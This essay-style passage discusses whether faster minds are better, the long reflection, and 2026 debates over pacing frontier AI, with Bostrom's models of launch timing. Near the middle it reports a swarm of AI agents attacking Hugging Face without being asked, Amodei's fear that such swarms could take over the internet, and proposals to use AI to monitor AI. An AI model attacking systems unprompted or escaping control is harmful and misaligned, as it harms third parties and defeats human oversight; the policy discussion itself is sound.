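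Bostrom and Ord's test for this bias applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks an increase would be bad, we ask whether a decrease would be good. If they say no, they are claiming that the present level is better than those on either side of it. That is rarely true, so they need to explain why it is true in this case. Bostrom and Ord apply the test mainly to intelligence, but it works for thinking speed too. We can ask someone who thinks it would be bad for everyone to think 10 per cent faster whether it would be good for everyone to think 10 per cent slower, and few people would say yes.

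People who praise slow thinking usually want a higher threshold for deciding, which slower brains would not provide.

The present speed might be best because evolution has already reached the right level. Bostrom and Ord give several reasons to doubt this for intelligence. Abstract reasoning is more useful in modern life than it was on the savanna. Larger brains once needed more food than people could spare, but food is now easy to get. Evolution may also have missed some improvements, and it favours traits that help us reproduce, whether or not they make us happy.

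Some psychologists use trade-offs to make the evolutionary argument more exact. A wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking harder, and mental abilities may compete in similar ways. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man with an apparently limitless memory who had trouble recognising faces, because he noticed every change of expression. Drugs that sharpen attention often help people with low initial ability, but do little for those with high ability or make their performance worse.

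A small calculation shows why such trade-offs are hard to improve. Suppose two abilities share one unit of a brain resource. If one gets x and the other gets 1 − x, their performances are √x and √(1 − x). Total performance is highest when each gets half. Raising the first ability's share to 0.6 improves its performance by 0.067 but lowers the second's by 0.075.

This is a good reason to be wary of tinkering with a healthy brain, but it applies less well to an emulation. Its owners could give it more hardware, which would increase the total resources its abilities share. Running it faster also wouldn't change the balance between those abilities, so it would notice and forget the same things as before.

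Other trade-offs come from the task, and more hardware does not remove them. Suppose a reader finds a fraction 1 − e^(−t) of a book's useful ideas in t minutes and needs five minutes to fetch the next book. To find ideas at the highest rate, the reader should spend about 2.1 minutes on each book. If the reader thinks 10,000 times faster but still waits five outside minutes for each book, the best time rises to about 10.8 subjective minutes. The trade-off changes how the reader should use the extra speed, but it does not show that the old speed was best.

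Human relationships provide a better explanation. People find company easiest with others who think at about the same speed, so each person's best speed is close to everyone else's, and thinking faster or slower would do harm. Bostrom and Ord recognise a similar case. In a society that values equality, making an average person better or worse off makes the society less equal. The argument from relationships therefore passes their test when one person considers speeding up alone. It gives no reason to prefer the present speed for everybody, because if all minds sped up together they could still keep each other company.

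The costs of change might also justify keeping things as they are. Bostrom and Ord give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would probably bring no benefit and would require new clothes, buildings and vehicles. They think such costs are usually poor reasons to reject greater intelligence, since people would pay them once and keep the benefits permanently. But a fast mind in an ordinary body would face a lasting burden, because it would have to wait for its mouth to form each word for as long as it had that body.

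The difference matters for their second test, which begins with a poison in the water supply that slightly damages everyone's brain. Scientists develop a permanent treatment that exactly offsets the damage, and surely people should take it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, so everyone who took the treatment will become more intelligent than before. Nobody would add more poison to prevent this, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the treatment would have been worth taking even without the poison. They then imagine a series of these disasters, which would eventually raise intelligence far above today's level, and ask at what point people should refuse the treatment or keep the poison.

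Suppose each poison slows thought by a tenth. One round of poison and treatment would leave everyone thinking about 11 per cent faster, which they might well welcome. After 22 rounds they would think ten times faster, and a sentence that takes five seconds to say would feel as if it took fifty. After 88 rounds they would have passed Bostrom's factor of 10,000. People who still had bodies would plausibly have good reason to stop long before then, although emulations in a virtual world might not.

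Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlook a way to meet its burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord themselves concede that the test tends to be less conclusive about very large changes. The best speed for a human mind might be 1.2 times the present one, or three times, or fifty. Someone who objects to a factor of 10,000 can accept any of these, and so does not have to defend the present speed.

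## Proposals to slow AI development and take time to reflect

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion want to slow AI development rather than build faster minds as soon as possible, which would be the obvious policy if such minds were better in themselves. They fear that haste could be fatal, and that even a safe explosion would give people enormous power before they had worked out how to use it. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a very long time thinking.

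### The long reflection

Ord describes the plan in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity first reaches existential security, meaning that the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and will stay low. During the long reflection that follows, people try to work out what kind of future would be best before committing to one. Ord guesses that the reflection would be worth spending centuries on. Ordinary life, science and politics would continue in the meantime, but people would postpone large, irreversible changes.

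One argument for delay is that some of our moral views are probably wrong, since earlier generations accepted practices, such as slavery, that now seem appalling. A powerful civilisation could make its mistakes permanent, perhaps by building them into machines that outlast it. If civilisation could last a billion years, 500 years of reflection would take up only 0.00005 per cent of that time, and would be worthwhile if it improved the remaining time by more than that percentage. But this calculation gives future generations as much weight as people alive today, who would all die during the wait.

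In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection will happen. He treats it as an ideal to approximate by keeping options open and letting societies with different values exist side by side. Robin Hanson objected in a 2021 blog post, *'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea*, that stopping anyone from making irreversible changes would take something like a world government, which might never give up its power. This is a serious problem for Ord's version, since a permanent world government could be the kind of irreversible mistake he wants to avoid, but the objection has less force against MacAskill's version.

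### Whether machines could do the reflecting

An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would live through 192 years in a week, so a group of them could plausibly do part of the work of a centuries-long reflection within a month. They could look for contradictions in moral theories, trace the theories' consequences and answer objections, which require only thought. But if intelligence does not guarantee good goals, as the orthogonality thesis holds, a mind with bad values might only get better at defending them. Somebody would have to check its conclusions, and humans could do so only at their own speed.

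Moral ideas also need testing in practice. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society needs "experiments of living", and some of these are slow. A new way of bringing up children shows its full effects only when the children have grown up. Simulated people could try it sooner, but the result would apply to us only if they were very like us, in which case a failed experiment would do them real harm.

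How long reflection must take also depends on whether people want only the right answer or want to reach it themselves. If only the answer matters, and the machines are trustworthy, a month might be enough. If people should govern their own future, they would still have to understand, argue about and perhaps reject whatever the machines proposed in that month. If just a tenth of a 200-year reflection had to happen at human speed, the whole process would take at least twenty years, no matter how fast the machines were.

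By late 2026 this had become a practical dispute over "handoverism", which means planning to let AI systems take charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that executives were criticising the view that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI, which they considered common inside Anthropic. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Mowshowitz thinks the criticism came largely from the rival company OpenAI, so the report is weak evidence about Anthropic. The AI researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak reject handing over control. Barak wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI. According to Mowshowitz, this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one.

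### The July letter and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories write that their companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want the option to take time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Competition prevents any company or country from taking that time alone.

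They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying that the world lacks these tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz stresses.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that an option to slow down is a good response. A reader could accept the first two and reject the third. Fist and Khan warn that slowing down could delay cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour, but they still favour preparing now, through policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

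AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers within a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. That requires a way to measure capability, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. The difficulty of ranking minds on one scale complicates both predictions of an intelligence explosion and attempts to regulate one.

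In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that companies must slow the improvement of their models, for two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet.

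He proposes three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators continuous access like that of employees, so that others can verify what the companies promise. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

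Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show the problems, so he believes that "even an extra year or two" spent on safety could greatly reduce the risk. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he would use the time to run companies more carefully, align models with human intentions, understand their inner workings, and test them.

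This work mostly belongs to the first stage of Ord's plan, getting safe, rather than to deciding what is worth doing. Amodei adds that society also needs time for public deliberation about how to use AI. In his June essay on policy, he had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Four years is a single US presidential term. A legislature that decided faster to catch up would have less time to hear objections, so Amodei would rather slow AI development as well.

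### A waiting period between models

On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation based on the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, powerful AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei proposes laws that would require companies to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Regulators could block training or deployment, and companies could not pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei gives no values for those levels. To limit the speed of development, he also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model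 to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic adopted a 14-day version itself. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

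A compulsory pause would affect Yudkowsky's speed series in the same way as a fixed training time. If all research paused for 14 days after each doubling, ten doublings would take about 4.4 years instead of four. With 90-day pauses, they would take about 6.5 years.

But Amodei's rule would not stop research during the wait, because the company could keep using its previous model. If that model already thinks 64 times faster than a person, it could do nearly sixteen years of thinking in 90 days, enough for almost eight doublings in Yudkowsky's series. The speed limit would therefore help most while machines are still fairly slow researchers. After that, slowing development would depend more on the limits on capability.

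Several critics consider these proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants developers to pause work on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50 per cent if companies press ahead as fast as they can. But he also fears that a late pause could fail, because very powerful AI might be stolen from a laboratory that had built it and then held it back.

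Others distrust those proposing the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the industry should regulate itself, and Amodei's November essay concedes that self-regulation is not enough. The first voluntary step supports Karpf's point. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were letting evaluators in without the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

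### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Most of those involved say they would welcome a slower pace. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse, but a company could still use the unreleased model to build the next one.

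The obstacle to slowing down is a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Two companies might both prefer slowing down together to racing each other. But each would gain customers by racing if the other slowed and lose them by slowing if the other raced, so each races whatever it expects the other to do. As Rodriguez points out, OpenAI wrote this reasoning into its safety rules in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. An agreement changes the incentives only if each side can see that the other is keeping it, which is why Amodei puts the evaluators first.

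Companies sometimes slow down on their own. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Such a pause can deal with faults in one company's model, but it does not stop rivals from continuing.

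Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China and preserve an American monopoly. That suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei proposes combining pacing with controls on chip exports, but without the controls the United States would have more reason to fear losing its lead.

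### Bostrom on the best time to launch

A slowdown would be difficult because of competition, and it could also be wrong because earlier progress might prevent deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes this case by comparing the development of superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence might cure ageing as well as disease.

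His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. With the death rate of healthy twenty-year-olds they would have about 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends heavily on curing ageing. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good.

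The 97 per cent figure is the level of risk at which average life expectancy breaks even, but at that level almost everybody would lose their remaining years in exchange for a small chance of an enormously long life. Bostrom's later models allow for people who value their thousandth year less than their next one.

They also allow launching later, after more work on safety. Let P be the risk of catastrophe at the moment of launch, m₀ the yearly death rate before it, and m₁ the rate after a success. Under his basic assumptions, waiting increases life expectancy as long as

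yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The left side is the safety gained by waiting, and the right side is roughly the share of people who die in the meantime and would have lived to benefit. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and an initial risk of 20 per cent, the best delays are:

| Cut in the remaining risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 20% |
| 10% | 8 months | 18.6% |
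| 20% | 3.2 years | 9.8% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.0% |

The pattern matches Bostrom's own finding that an early launch is better when progress on safety is either very slow or very fast, because waiting gains little if progress is slow and a short wait is enough if it is fast. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

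Caring less about the distant future normally favours a longer delay, because the centuries of extra life count for less while the danger of dying soon still counts almost fully. But if life after the launch would be much better, the same impatience favours launching sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst off also favours a shorter delay.

For many cases, Bostrom prefers a strategy of "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This agrees with Amodei's view that a pause is most useful once researchers have powerful models to study. It fits less well with Christiano's fear of theft, because the pause would come when there was most to steal.

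In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this kind of argument for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the introduction to the forum version of his paper that a final judgement would have to consider other important factors, and that he left out the perspective that includes future generations.

The model also overstates the deaths from a short delay by a factor of about three. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of a world population of roughly 8.3 billion. The average person has about 40 years left because death rates are low for most people now and rise steeply with age.

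### What a year's delay costs, and to whom

A simpler calculation avoids this problem. Suppose a successful launch would save everyone still alive, and that a delay of one year would put off the benefits by one year. Let d be the share of people who would die during that year, and P the risk of a fatal catastrophe without the delay. Without it, a person's chance of reaching the benefits is 1 − P. With it, the person has to survive the year first and then face a smaller risk. The delay improves their chances if it cuts the risk by more than

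(1 − P) × d ÷ (1 − d).

If P is 10 per cent, the break-even points are:

| Whose interests count | Share lost through the delay | Break-even cut in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| People in their mid-eighties | about 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Everyone alive | 0.75% | 0.68 points |
| Healthy twenty-year-olds | 0.07% | 0.06 points |
| Everyone alive and 100 times as many future people | 0.007% | 0.007 points |

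For everyone now alive, a year's delay is worth 62 million deaths if it lowers the risk from 10 per cent to about 9.3 per cent or less. Amodei does not estimate how much a year of safety work would lower the risk, and nobody has measured it, but he hopes for a much larger reduction than that. An even smaller reduction would be enough if AI could prevent only some of those deaths. Existing models would also stay in use during a slowdown, and Rodriguez argues that they could transform medicine by themselves.

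People in their mid-eighties would gain from a year's delay only if it removed the risk entirely, whereas a healthy student would gain from almost any reduction in risk. The two groups could agree on every fact about AI and still want different launch dates. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, notes that concern for people alive today favours speed. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom found that very long delays could be best if future generations count fully and the delays make extinction less likely.

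The last row assumes that nothing but AI threatens those future people. If war, engineered diseases and other dangers had a one in a thousand chance of ending humanity during the year, the break-even cut would rise from 0.007 points to about 0.1. That is still less than the cut people alive today would need, but future generations would also be better off with the launch once another year of safety work removed less risk than those other dangers added. Ord's centuries of reflection avoid this problem only because he has humanity reach existential security first.
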